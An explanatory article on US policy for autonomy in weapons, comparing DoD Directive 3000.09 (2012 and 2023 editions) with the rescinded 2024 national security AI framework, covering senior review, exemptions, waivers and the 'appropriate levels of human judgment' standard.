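# AI and the use of force: the 2024 US national security AI framework and DoD Directive 3000.09

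## What are the two documents, and whom do they bind?

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as DoD Directive 3000.09 (the Directive), is a policy on weapons that can carry out part or all of an attack without a person controlling each step. The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (the 2024 framework) was a set of White House rules for federal agencies that used AI for intelligence, military command and similar work. The two documents overlapped on one subject, AI in weapons, for which the framework referred agencies to the Directive.

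The framework is no longer in force. President Donald Trump rescinded it in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), and in the same memorandum he ordered the Pentagon to update the Directive. The main dates are these:

- 21 November 2012: Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signs the first edition of the Directive.
- 25 January 2023: a new edition, approved by Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks, takes effect and cancels the old one.
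- 24 October 2024: the White House issues NSM-25, a presidential memorandum on AI and national security, together with the 2024 framework.
- 5 June 2026: Trump issues NSPM-11, which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", the framework included.
- 3 September 2026: the 90 days that Trump gave the Pentagon to update the Directive run out.

The 2023 edition changed less than the ten-year gap might suggest. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, a Pentagon news article, reported that the core of the policy had not changed. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office in charge of the revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense, a trade news site. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* cites a requirement to reissue directives within set periods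 as one reason for the update, alongside changes in the world and in the department. NSPM-11 now calls for a review every year, so it will matter more which edition someone is quoting.

### Orders inside the executive branch

A presidential national security memorandum is a written instruction from the President to officials who work under him. Joe Biden issued NSMs and Trump issues NSPMs, but the instrument is much the same. Biden addressed NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), to 26 officials, from the Vice President to the Director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. He gave them three objectives: to lead the world in developing safe AI, to put powerful AI to use in national security with appropriate safeguards, and to build up international rules. A classified annex dealt with more sensitive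 matters. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes the memorandum as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector.

Congress does not vote on such a memorandum, and a President cannot use it to override a statute. The closing provisions of NSPM-11 require agencies to carry it out consistently with applicable law, and only as far as Congress has provided the money. A later President can undo a memorandum with a signature; NSM-25, for example, lasted a little over nineteen months.

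The 2024 framework accompanied NSM-25, the memorandum in which Biden told department heads to issue guidance to their own components on managing the risks of AI. The framework set out what agencies had to forbid, assess, test and monitor. It named eight officials as covered department heads: the Secretaries of Defense, Homeland Security, Energy, State, the Treasury and Commerce, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence. It also covered the head of any other covered agency that used AI as part of a national security system. The National Security Council's Deputies Committee, where the departments' second-ranking officials sit, could revise the framework at a meeting, without a new presidential memorandum.

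A DoD directive comes from one level further down. It is the Pentagon's instruction to itself. The Directive binds the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the military departments that run the Army, Navy and Air Force, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands that conduct operations, the defense agencies, and every other organisation within the department. It does not bind the State Department or the CIA. Nor does it bind an arms manufacturer directly, although a manufacturer has little use for a weapon that its customer's own rules keep out of service. (The department now also goes by another name. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on autonomous weapons explains that an executive order of September 2025 introduced "Department of War" as a secondary designation, and NSPM-11 accordingly gives its orders to the "Secretary of War".)

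None of these documents gives anyone a right to sue. A note in the 2024 framework disclaims any right or benefit "enforceable at law or in equity" against the United States, its agencies or its staff, and NSPM-11 ends with the same disclaimer. The Directive has no such clause, but its duties fall on Pentagon officials and bodies, and nothing in its text gives a claim to a person injured by a weapon. The law of war binds American forces regardless of White House or Pentagon policy, and both the framework and the Directive instruct officials to comply with it.

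The rules still bind the people they address. An officer who ignores a directive answers to superiors, and a department that ignores one may have to answer to inspectors and to Congress. But the rules' effect depends on the institution's willingness to follow them, which there is some reason to doubt. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by a congressional watchdog. By that account, officials acknowledged that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects do not always adhere closely to its own AI guidelines. Those guidelines are broader than the Directive, so the finding is not evidence that anyone has broken the Directive.

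### One covers weapons, the other covered uses of AI

The Directive is about autonomy, which is not quite the same as AI. It predates the current generation of AI by a decade, and it applies whether a weapon picks out targets by simple signal processing or with a neural network. It covers the weapon's whole life, from design and purchase through testing to use in combat. The stated aim of both the 2012 and 2023 editions is to make failures that could lead to "unintended engagements" less likely and less damaging. The 2023 edition defines an unintended engagement as a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The term includes civilian harm beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

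The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed drones or munitions that an operator guides by hand. The last exclusion on its list, for autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", has the largest consequences for AI.

The 2024 framework applied wherever an agency used AI as a component of a national security system, which federal law defines, roughly, as an information system used for intelligence, for military command, in weapons or for similar functions. It governed only the AI function, not the rest of the computer system around it. Agencies' other uses of AI came under a separate memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, and every federal use of AI was supposed to fall under one document or the other. The framework prohibited some uses outright and attached conditions to others, and it gave agencies 180 days to start following its minimum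 practices for high-impact uses. That period ended in April 2025, so agencies were required to follow the practices for less than fourteen months before Trump rescinded the framework.

The Pentagon was therefore subject to both documents. The Directive applied to its weapons, and the framework applied to much of the software its analysts and planners used before anyone fired a weapon.

### Where AI can enter a strike

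Armed forces divide a strike into steps in various ways, and the formal versions use a lot of jargon. A simplified version has seven steps. Suppose the target is a mobile missile launcher.

1. Find. A drone films a vehicle under some trees. Software can search hours of such footage and flag the few seconds that matter.
2. Identify. Analysts work out whether the vehicle is a launcher or a fuel truck. An image classifier can propose a label, usually with a score for how confident it is.
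3. Nominate. Staff officers put the launcher forward as a target. Software can rank it against other candidates, or draw up the list in the first place.
4. Estimate civilian harm. Specialists forecast which people and buildings nearby the explosion would hit, a task known as collateral damage estimation. AI can look for civilians in the imagery or model the blast.
5. Approve. A commander with the necessary authority decides whether to strike. The decision may belong to a person while AI has produced much of what is on that person's screen.
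6. Engage. A crew launches the weapon. Autonomy inside the weapon can time the shot or steer it on to the target, and in some weapons it can choose the target as well.
7. Assess. Analysts check what the strike did and whether to repeat it. Software can compare images from before and after.

Both documents address parts of this sequence. The Directive lists functions that a weapon may perform on its own and still count as only semi-autonomous, among them tracking and identifying potential targets, cueing them to an operator, prioritizing selected targets, and timing the shot. The framework singled out the fourth step, barring agencies from using AI to estimate collateral damage without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff.

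Whether the Directive covers a program depends largely on where the program is used. If a program that recognises launchers in images is installed in a missile, it can guide the missile to what it recognises, and an error may lead directly to an explosion. The Directive covers that missile. In a headquarters, the same program draws a box around a vehicle on an analyst's monitor, and several people have a chance to disagree before anything happens. Software used this second way is called targeting decision support. It finds, ranks or recommends targets, or estimates the effects of a strike, and leaves the decision to a person. A stand-alone program of this kind would ordinarily fall under the Directive's exclusion for systems that are not weapon systems.

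The boundary is less clear than this suggests. Cueing a target to an operator is a kind of advice, and the Directive covers it when a weapon system does the cueing. Coverage therefore depends heavily on whether a given piece of software belongs to a weapon system. The Directive refers the reader to a separate Pentagon dictionary for the meaning of "weapon system".

AI that only advises is not necessarily safer. If the advice comes quickly and in bulk, the person who approves it may have little time to check it. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported on a September 2026 congressional hearing at which witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI has helped to make.

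### The loop, and three classes of weapon

Public debate about these weapons mostly describes human control in terms of a loop. A human is "in the loop" if the machine cannot act until a person approves the action, and "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.

*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the Directive's 2023 reissue, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy and that the Directive does not require a human in the loop. The 2023 edition does not use the phrase either. The 2024 framework did, but for nuclear weapons: it forbade agencies to use AI to remove a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a President's decision to begin or end their use.

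The Directive sorts weapons by who selects the target:

- An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and stop an engagement, but need not approve each one.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system is one intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

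Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous ones, so the directive has two basic categories. The 2012 edition's definition of an autonomous weapon included thephrase "human operator", as *weapons autonomy*, a notice from the Federation of American Scientists, recorded at the time. The 2023 edition drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change seems to make no practical difference.

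"On the loop" matches the operator-supervised class fairly well. "In the loop" fits the semi-autonomous class less well, because the operator can choose the target well before impact. A "fire and forget" missile that switches on its seeker in flight and homes in without further help counts as semi-autonomous, provided that procedures make it likely that only the targets the operator chose are within the seeker's view. The operator may also choose a specific target group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is too broad to count as a specific target group, so a weapon that can seek out and attack any tank of that model is autonomous, even if an operator chose the model.

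These definitions matter because the Directive requires senior review mainly for autonomous weapons. In that review, top Pentagon officials must approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. People still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, and the Directive's definitions are in dispute. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that they should be updated rather than replaced.

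## What does Directive 3000.09 require of an autonomous weapon?

The Directive sets design, testing and legal standards for all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and requires senior review of some autonomous ones. It does not ban any kind of weapon. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, described two misreadings of the 2012 edition. The campaign group Human Rights Watch called it a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, while some Pentagon leaders thought the review requirement was a barrier to building them. Horowitz's office wrote the 2023 edition partly to dispel the belief in a ban, but in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) he complained that the belief had persisted.

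### Scope and exclusions

The 2023 edition covers a weapon from design to use, and the Department of Defense includes guided munitions that can select targets automatically. The force need not be lethal or even physical, so a weapon that jams enemy radar can fall within the scope too. Seven things are outside it:

- autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms, whether a crew, a remote operator or software controls them
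- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser-guided or wire-guided ones
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

The directive's 2012 edition had no equivalent of the last item, and its exclusion for unarmed platforms covered only unmanned ones. Neither edition gives reasons for the list. Some exclusions are easy to understand, since an unguided shell, for example, has no autonomy to regulate. But a mine goes off without an operator deciding at that moment, so lack of autonomy can't be the reason for leaving mines out.

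### Standards for every covered weapon

The Directive's best-known design rule is that a weapon must let its commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People disagree about what that phrase requires, but the related design rules are more concrete. A weapon must complete each engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

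A trained operator must be able to understand the controls. They must show the weapon's status, make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the machine's, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The technology and the data behind it should be transparent, auditable and explainable to the relevant staff, which is hard to achieve with a neural network. But the Directive requires only "appropriate" technology in this respect, in keeping with the harm that a wrong engagement could do, so designers have some discretion.

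Directive 3000.09 has a separate section on testing, which requires engineers to verify that the hardware and software meet their specification and validate that they do the job. Developmental tests take place while engineers are still working on the design, and operational tests put the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and test repeatedly against cyberattack. These requirements apply however the Pentagon buys the weapon, and they also cover semi-autonomous weapons.

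The Directive sets extra requirements for autonomous weapons that use AI. It keeps these rules separate because, as an official told Garamone, not every autonomous weapon will contain AI. Testers must confirm that the AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's autonomy algorithms on new data. Quick reprogramming matters in war because an enemy can change its decoys or camouflage faster than a normal purchasing cycle can respond. The weapon must also conform to the Pentagon's 2020 AI Ethical Principles, which call for AI that staff can disengage or deactivate if it behaves in unintended ways.

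Testing continues after the weapon enters service. If a software update creates a new operating state, or a new way to move between states (such as from searching to attacking), the Pentagon's director of operational testing can order more tests, up to a full retest of the system. The Congressional Research Service interprets this to mean that a weapon must be tested again after changes caused by machine learning. That is broadly right, although the Directive leaves the amount of retesting largely to the director.

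The armed services must certify that operators have been trained on what the system can do and the tactics for using it, and they must review that training periodically. When they buy or modify a weapon, they must also have lawyers review whether it complies with domestic and international law, particularly the law of war.

The stated aim of these requirements is to make unintended engagements rarer and less harmful. The Directive defines failure broadly to include human error, software bugs, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield, so designers must account for enemy deception as well as malfunctions. The 2023 edition specifies that minimising failures means reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. The Directive gives no figure for acceptable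 risk, but it makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

### Which weapons need senior review?

The Directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. It begins when someone proposes a weapon, or a modification of one, for formal development or for fielding, and it runs roughly like this:

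1. Has an earlier senior review already covered the weapon, or is it for use only as a semi-autonomous weapon? If either is true, it needs no new review.
2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, against attacks that arrive very fast or in overwhelming numbers? If so, and if it selects only materiel (equipment rather than people) as targets, it is exempt.
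3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels, again with only materiel as targets? It is exempt.
4. Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, and only to materiel? It is exempt.
5. A weapon that has reached this point goes to senior review. If the reviewers approve, the program proceeds under the usual purchasing rules. If they refuse, the Pentagon may not develop or field the weapon.

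A later version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside what the officials approved. Adding autonomy to an existing weapon can also bring it under the review for the first time.

The Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that has protected Navy ships since 1980. A sailor can switch it to an automatic mode that shoots at incoming missiles or aircraft faster than a person could. Horowitz describes it as exempt from review because it is purely defensive. The directive's exemption is a little narrower, because it covers defensive weapons only when they target materiel. A defensive gun that fired automatically at people approaching a base would need review.

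The Harpy is an Israeli drone that, from the early 1990s, could search for radar emitters and destroy them. Tan considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. An American equivalent built for attack would fit none of the exemptions.

With the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, the answer depends on how the military means to use it. The drone can recognise and track targets by itself. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, which Tan cites, the operator makes the final call on whether to engage. If the military intends to use it only in that way, the Altius counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, even if the same hardware could do without the operator. Were it to have an autonomous mode that the military meant to use, it would need one. (The Congressional Research Service describes the review as applying to "covered"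 semi-autonomous weapons too. That fits the 2012 wording better than the 2023 text, which exempts purely semi-autonomous weapons.)

If a service believes its weapon is exempt, that exemption must be documented before formal development and again before fielding. The Directive requires the Pentagon to include this rule in its purchasing guidance. An exempt weapon must still pass the ordinary tests and legal review.

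### Who approves, and what they must find

Three officials must all approve at each of two stages, before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking military officer, take part in both decisions. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

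The officials look at plans and designs before development, and at demonstrated results before fielding:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators the means to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training allow it |
| Limits on an engagement | The weapon is designed to stay within intended limits of time and area, or else to stop or get more operator input | No separate finding |
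| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it | No separate finding |
| Safety and security | The design addresses failures and minimises them | The protections are in place, with monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions, and have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
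| Training and controls | No separate finding | Training is adequate and the controls are understandable |
| AI | Plans exist for following the AI Ethical Principles | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

Horowitz calls this a simple checklist built from existing rules and says any weapon should be able to pass. It does overlap heavily with the standards for every weapon. The review mainly adds a requirement for personal approval from very senior officials, who can refuse. Horowitz thinks this second look from the top may also make troops more willing to trust a weapon.

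The timing depends on the definitions of "formal development" and "fielding". In a major program, formal development begins at "Milestone B", the decision to move from maturing the technology to engineering the product. In smaller programs, it begins after the preliminary design review. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, rather than for tests, exercises or experiments, however the Pentagon bought it. A prototype counts as fielded once a unit has it for operations.

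Teams can do research, build prototypes and run experiments before they need any senior approval. Horowitz also argues that nothing in the Directive regulates these activities. This is too broad, because the Directive's scope includes design and testing, and its definition of fielding covers a prototype used in war.

#### The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group

The 2023 edition created a working group to support the officials who decide whether to approve a weapon. Its members come from the offices of the three under secretaries, the General Counsel, the chief digital and AI officer, the director of operational testing and the Joint Staff. They must all be federal employees or serving military personnel, which excludes contractors.

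The group helps the senior officials weigh the department's various interests, but it has no vote on a weapon. It also advises the services, but only when asked, on whether a weapon needs review and what problems the reviewers are likely to raise. Horowitz described the group as essentially a clearing house for people unsure whether their system would fall under the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

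#### The waiver

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Any one of the four officials involved in the reviews may request a waiver. The Directive does not define urgent need, set an expiry date for a waiver or require a review afterwards. Human Rights Watch (2023) drew attention to the waiver in its assessment of the new edition. The Pentagon must now notify Congress when it issues a waiver.

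A waiver removes only the approvals and the findings that go with them. The general testing rules and the services' duty to conduct a legal review still apply because they appear elsewhere in the Directive. DoD could therefore lawfully field an urgently needed weapon without three senior officials confirming that the required tests had been done.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Horowitz described the new edition as "minor clarifications and refinements", in remarks that Inside Defense, a trade news service, reported. The human judgment standard and the two rounds of approval did carry over. Some of the other changes are more than editorial:

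| Subject | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Military reviewer | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Vice Chairman |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Those defending manned installations and platforms | Also those defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and those connected by network to the site they defend |
| Targets of those weapons | Anything except humans | Materiel |
| Lost communications | A specific rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms | No specific rule |
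| "Specific target group" | Undefined | Defined |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| AI | No rules specific to AI | Ethical principles and extra testing |
| Waiver | Could not lift the legal review | No such exception |

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles may matter most as the Pentagon buys more drones. A weapon defending a crewed ship or a base is exempt only when used for local defence against fast or massed attacks. The exemption for defending uncrewed craft has no such condition. An operator-supervised weapon on a robot boat might therefore qualify even against a threat that was neither fast nor massed, provided it was defending a deployed craft.

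In 2012, the Department of Defense sensibly required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform not start choosing its own targets if it lost its link to the operator. The directive's 2023 edition drops this requirement, but its definitions preserve most of the effect. A drone designed to pick new targets after losing contact counts as autonomous and needs senior review unless an exemption applies.

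The waiver clause changed in two ways. In 2012 the three reviewing officials seem to have had to request a waiver together, whereas now one can request it alone. The 2012 clause also expressly protected the legal review from being waived, and the current clause does not. Another paragraph still requires the services to conduct legal reviews, so the second change removes only the senior officials' check that the review is complete.

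The 2023 update also softened the directive's wording. Measures that were supposed to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected are now to provide "sufficient confidence" that they will. The new phrase more accurately describes what testing can establish, but it is also easier to satisfy. Kahn's overall judgment that the update clarified the policy more than it changed it still seems fair.

### The review in practice

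Very little is public about how the Pentagon has used the review. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive was first issued, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". The outlet's two possible explanations were that no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with the potential to kill, or that any weapon that did had received a waiver.

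Kahn's and Horowitz's accounts make the first explanation more plausible. If people inside the department believed that the Directive prohibited autonomous weapons, or that the review would be an ordeal, they had a reason to keep a human selecting the targets. The statement is also less surprising because long-standing automatic defences such as the Phalanx are exempt from the review.

After that, the Pentagon became less forthcoming. Human Rights Watch recorded that at a briefing on 30 January 2023, an official would not tell civil society groups whether any weapon had gone through the review under the 2012 edition. In March, Kahn wrote that she knew of no evidence that the position had changed since 2019. In September, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, and later declined to add anything.

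The best sign of activity comes from August 2023, when a senior Pentagon specialist in autonomy and AI told the same outlet that the department had started the process and was applying the rigour of the new edition, but that the details were classified. The claim comes from one unnamed official, and starting the process might mean anything from early advice to a decision by the three reviewers.

Around that time the Pentagon launched Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. Deputy Secretary Hicks said Replicator systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. But DefenseScoop (2024) reported that an official on the program said her team would work with the policy office to speed up the review where the Directive applied, though she did not name any drone that needed one.

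No weapon is publicly known to have completed the review, failed it or received a waiver. In June, DefenseScoop (2026) still described the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the Directive. The Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons. According to Tan, the natural reading of the Directive is that the military does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons. But the text permits such weapons once the right officials have approved them, and a classified approval would not be public.

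### The tanks that scatter

Even with full disclosure, it would sometimes be hard to say whether a weapon needs senior review. In Tan's example, aerial reconnaissance spots a "particular formation of enemy tanks", and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to destroy it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to seek cover, and it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one.

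Tan is mainly concerned with responsibility. If the drones go on to break the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be held responsible. The example also matters for senior review, because the answer determines which class of weapon the swarm belongs to.

If the scattered tanks still count as the group the operator selected, then a person has chosen the targets and the drones are only finding them again. The Directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to acquire, track and identify potential targets, so the swarm would need no senior review.

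Now suppose the group no longer existed once the formation broke up. The operator's choice wouldn't cover the tanks that the drones find, so the software would be selecting the targets and the swarm would be autonomous. It would need senior review, because no exemption applies to a swarm that is attacking with lethal force and isn't defending anything.

The phrase "specific target group" supports both answers. The Directive defines it as a discrete group of potential targets. Ten tanks are still the same ten tanks after they separate, which favours the first answer, but tanks hiding in ten different places are hardly a formation, which favours the second. The definition sets no time or geographic limit and does not address groups that disperse.

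The Directive's definition of target selection also does little to distinguish autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones. The 2012 edition defined it as the determination that a target "is to be engaged". The 2023 edition changed this to the "identification" of a target for engagement. A drone that finds and attacks a hidden tank has in some sense identified a target, but a semi-autonomous weapon may also identify potential targets.

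Suppose the Pentagon chose the first answer and treated the group as a list of individual vehicles. The drones would have to tell those ten tanks from any others, and software that recognises a model of tank cannot necessarily recognise one particular tank. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the ten could be anywhere in a circle of roughly 300 square kilometres, and other tanks of the same model might be there too. A swarm that attacks every matching tank within that circle is attacking a type of target, which the Directive expressly excludes from the definition. Limiting the search area makes mistakes less likely, but the software still selects the targets within it.

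One possible compromise is to extend the rule for "fire and forget" missiles, which depends on how likely the seeker is to detect only the chosen targets. A swarm sent across an empty desert might then qualify as semi-autonomous, while the same swarm over a crowded front would not. But the swarm's classification would vary from one launch to the next, and senior officials have to approve the weapon long before any launch.

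The service must decide during design what the software will do if the formation has gone. The swarm remains semi-autonomous if the drones break off or ask the operator to choose again, though asking requires a working radio link, which the enemy may be jamming. If the designers intend the drones to keep searching for any matching tank, the case for senior review looks strong. The Directive also forbids commanders to use a weapon outside its exemption without specific approval. A commander who set a semi-autonomous swarm to search this way could therefore break the rule even without modifying the drones.

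Tan wants the Pentagon to define how tightly bounded a target group must be. Until it does, a military service that wants to avoid two rounds of approval has a reason to treat the scattered tanks as one group. The working group will advise on that choice only if the service asks.

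## What does "appropriate levels of human judgment" mean?

Before the Pentagon can field an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, three officials must verify that the weapon lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The services must design every other covered weapon to the same standard. The Directive's glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "fielding", but not "appropriate" or "judgment". Readers have to infer the meaning from the rest of the text and from what American officials have said about it.

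### The words of the rule

The Directive's policy is that weapons "will be designed to allow" this judgment. This is a requirement for the weapon's design, so a well-designed weapon meets it even if its crew is careless. A separate paragraph requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with "appropriate care" and within the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. The services must also certify that training has prepared operators to exercise judgment, and the Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles commit staff to "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in their use of AI.

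The 2012 edition of the directive used "shall" where the 2023 edition uses "will". Human Rights Watch pointed out that "shall" indicates a legal obligation, while "will" suggests that something is certain to happen. A Pentagon official replied that the change was only for consistency with the department's style guide. The guide does tell drafters not to use "shall", so there is little reason to think the new wording weakens the rule.

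The judgment can belong to "commanders and operators". An operator operates the weapon or its platform, while a commander may be hundreds of kilometres away and may have decided the day before. Before development, the senior reviewers consider what judgment the design allows in the "envisioned planning and employment processes", so decisions made in a planning room count as well as those made at a console.

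The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" refers to more than one level but gives no scale for measuring them. "The use of force" is broader than a decision to fire at one target. The March 2026 primer by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's non-partisan research staff, interprets the phrase as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. The phrase does not require manual control of the weapon. "Human" is probably its least flexible word, since a commander may rely on software but the software's output can't itself be the human judgment.

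### A weapon that picks its own target

A drone might fly to a stretch of coast, search for air-defence radars and dive at the first one it finds. This can comply with the Directive even though nobody looks at that particular radar before the drone hits it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a person has to weigh up the conditions and decide to deploy the weapon, after which it may act on its own.

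The commander therefore makes a general judgment before launch. For example, the commander might decide that enemy radars on this coast are lawful targets, that civilians are unlikely to be near them, and that the drone may search for 40 minutes. The drone must stay within those limits, or else break off or request more input. But the commander cannot know whether an ambulance will be parked beside the radar in the 35th minute. The senior reviewers are supposed to check that the design and the plan for using the weapon account for that kind of risk, because no human judgment after launch will make up for it if they don't.

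The standard rules out some designs. A drone would presumably fail if the commander couldn't limit its search, if the operator couldn't tell which mode it was in, or if nobody had taught the crew how often it mistakes a weather radar for a military one. But the Directive sets no maximum for the area, the duration or the number of attacks. A drone might search one stretch of coast for 40 minutes or a whole province for a week. A person makes the initial decision in both cases, and the Directive doesn't specify when that decision becomes too general to count as appropriate human judgment.

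Some descriptions of the policy make it sound stricter than it is. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a commentary on American positions at the UN, says that commanders and operators must retain the ability to intervene in and override a weapon's functions. The Directive makes that ability part of its definition of an operator-supervised weapon, but it also expressly allows for other kinds of autonomous weapons. Its rules on switching off functions and on AI that behaves in unintended ways don't require operators to be able to communicate with every weapon after launch.

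### What the United States has told the UN

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty, and since 2017 in a formal group of experts. The US delegation has defended the Directive's phrase in these talks for years. According to Tan, the US mission explained in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates.

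In an August 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the United States called "appropriate" a flexible term and said that "there is not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment". The right level could vary by weapon, domain (such as air or sea), type of warfare and operational context, and even between functions of a single weapon. Tan adds two more factors, the time available to engage and the ways the weapon might fail.

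In the Lieber Institute commentary's example, a counter-drone system in a high-threat environment may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition (a drone that waits over an area before diving on a target) in a complex urban area. The counter-drone system may have only seconds to respond to an incoming drone, whereas the loitering munition may be above many civilians and its operator may have time to look.

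In the March 2026 session, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. "Good faith" emphasizes the commander's state of mind. A commander who was honest but badly mistaken might have acted in good faith, and whether the mistake violated the standard would then depend on what "care" requires.

In *A human touch*, a chapter on how the standard developed, Saxon (2016) says the drafters of the Directive's first edition defined autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets because they wanted to focus on lethality. They considered lethality the most critical aspect of autonomy, and the one where human judgment and the law of armed conflict apply. This helps explain why the standard concerns the use of force and not, say, navigation.

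Saxon argued that autonomous technology would keep getting faster, that armed forces would feel pressure to exploit the speed, and that the standard would eventually become "ineffective and irrelevant". He also thought the distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons was already fading. He cited an American anti-ship missile that the United States classed as semi-autonomous, though it could fly hundreds of miles after release and then identify and destroy a target without human oversight.

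It is hard to say what would prove Saxon right. If having less time makes less judgment appropriate, then no weapon is too fast to meet the standard, and the standard could remain formally unchanged while requiring less and less judgment from anyone.

### The rival standard

Many governments and campaigners want a rule that requires "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic have proposed one with three parts:

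- a ban on weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control
- a ban on autonomous weapons that target people
- rules to ensure that nobody uses any other autonomous weapon without meaningful human control

Those who prefer "control" do so because it covers both the judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. The commander who launched the radar-hunting drone exercised judgment, but no longer has control if they then learn about the ambulance and cannot call the drone back.

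The Pentagon has moved away from the word "control". The 2012 edition of Directive 3000.09 referred to failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", and the 2023 edition dropped that phrase. An official told civil society groups that the Pentagon deleted it "for technical accuracy", and that people had been asking how control differed from judgment. The phrase was about losing a weapon to hackers or other outsiders, so removing it did not in itself reduce the operator's role.

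Human Rights Watch and the clinic also object that neither edition makes clear what an appropriate level of judgment is or who will determine it. They are right about the first point but only partly right about the second, because the Directive gives the decision to three senior officials for weapons that need their review, and otherwise leaves it mostly to the service that builds the weapon. But the Pentagon doesn't publish those decisions, so outsiders can't work out the standard from past cases.

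Tan considers the rival standard, "meaningful human control", equally ambiguous, and diplomats have since made it more flexible. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the term "context-appropriate human control and judgment" was one of the main themes of the 2025 talks. The Lieber Institute counted more than 70 states that supported a binding standard of one kind or the other in March 2026. The American complaint about rigid thresholds is weaker against a text that says "context-appropriate". States still disagree about whether people must have control as well as judgment, and whether the rule should be binding.

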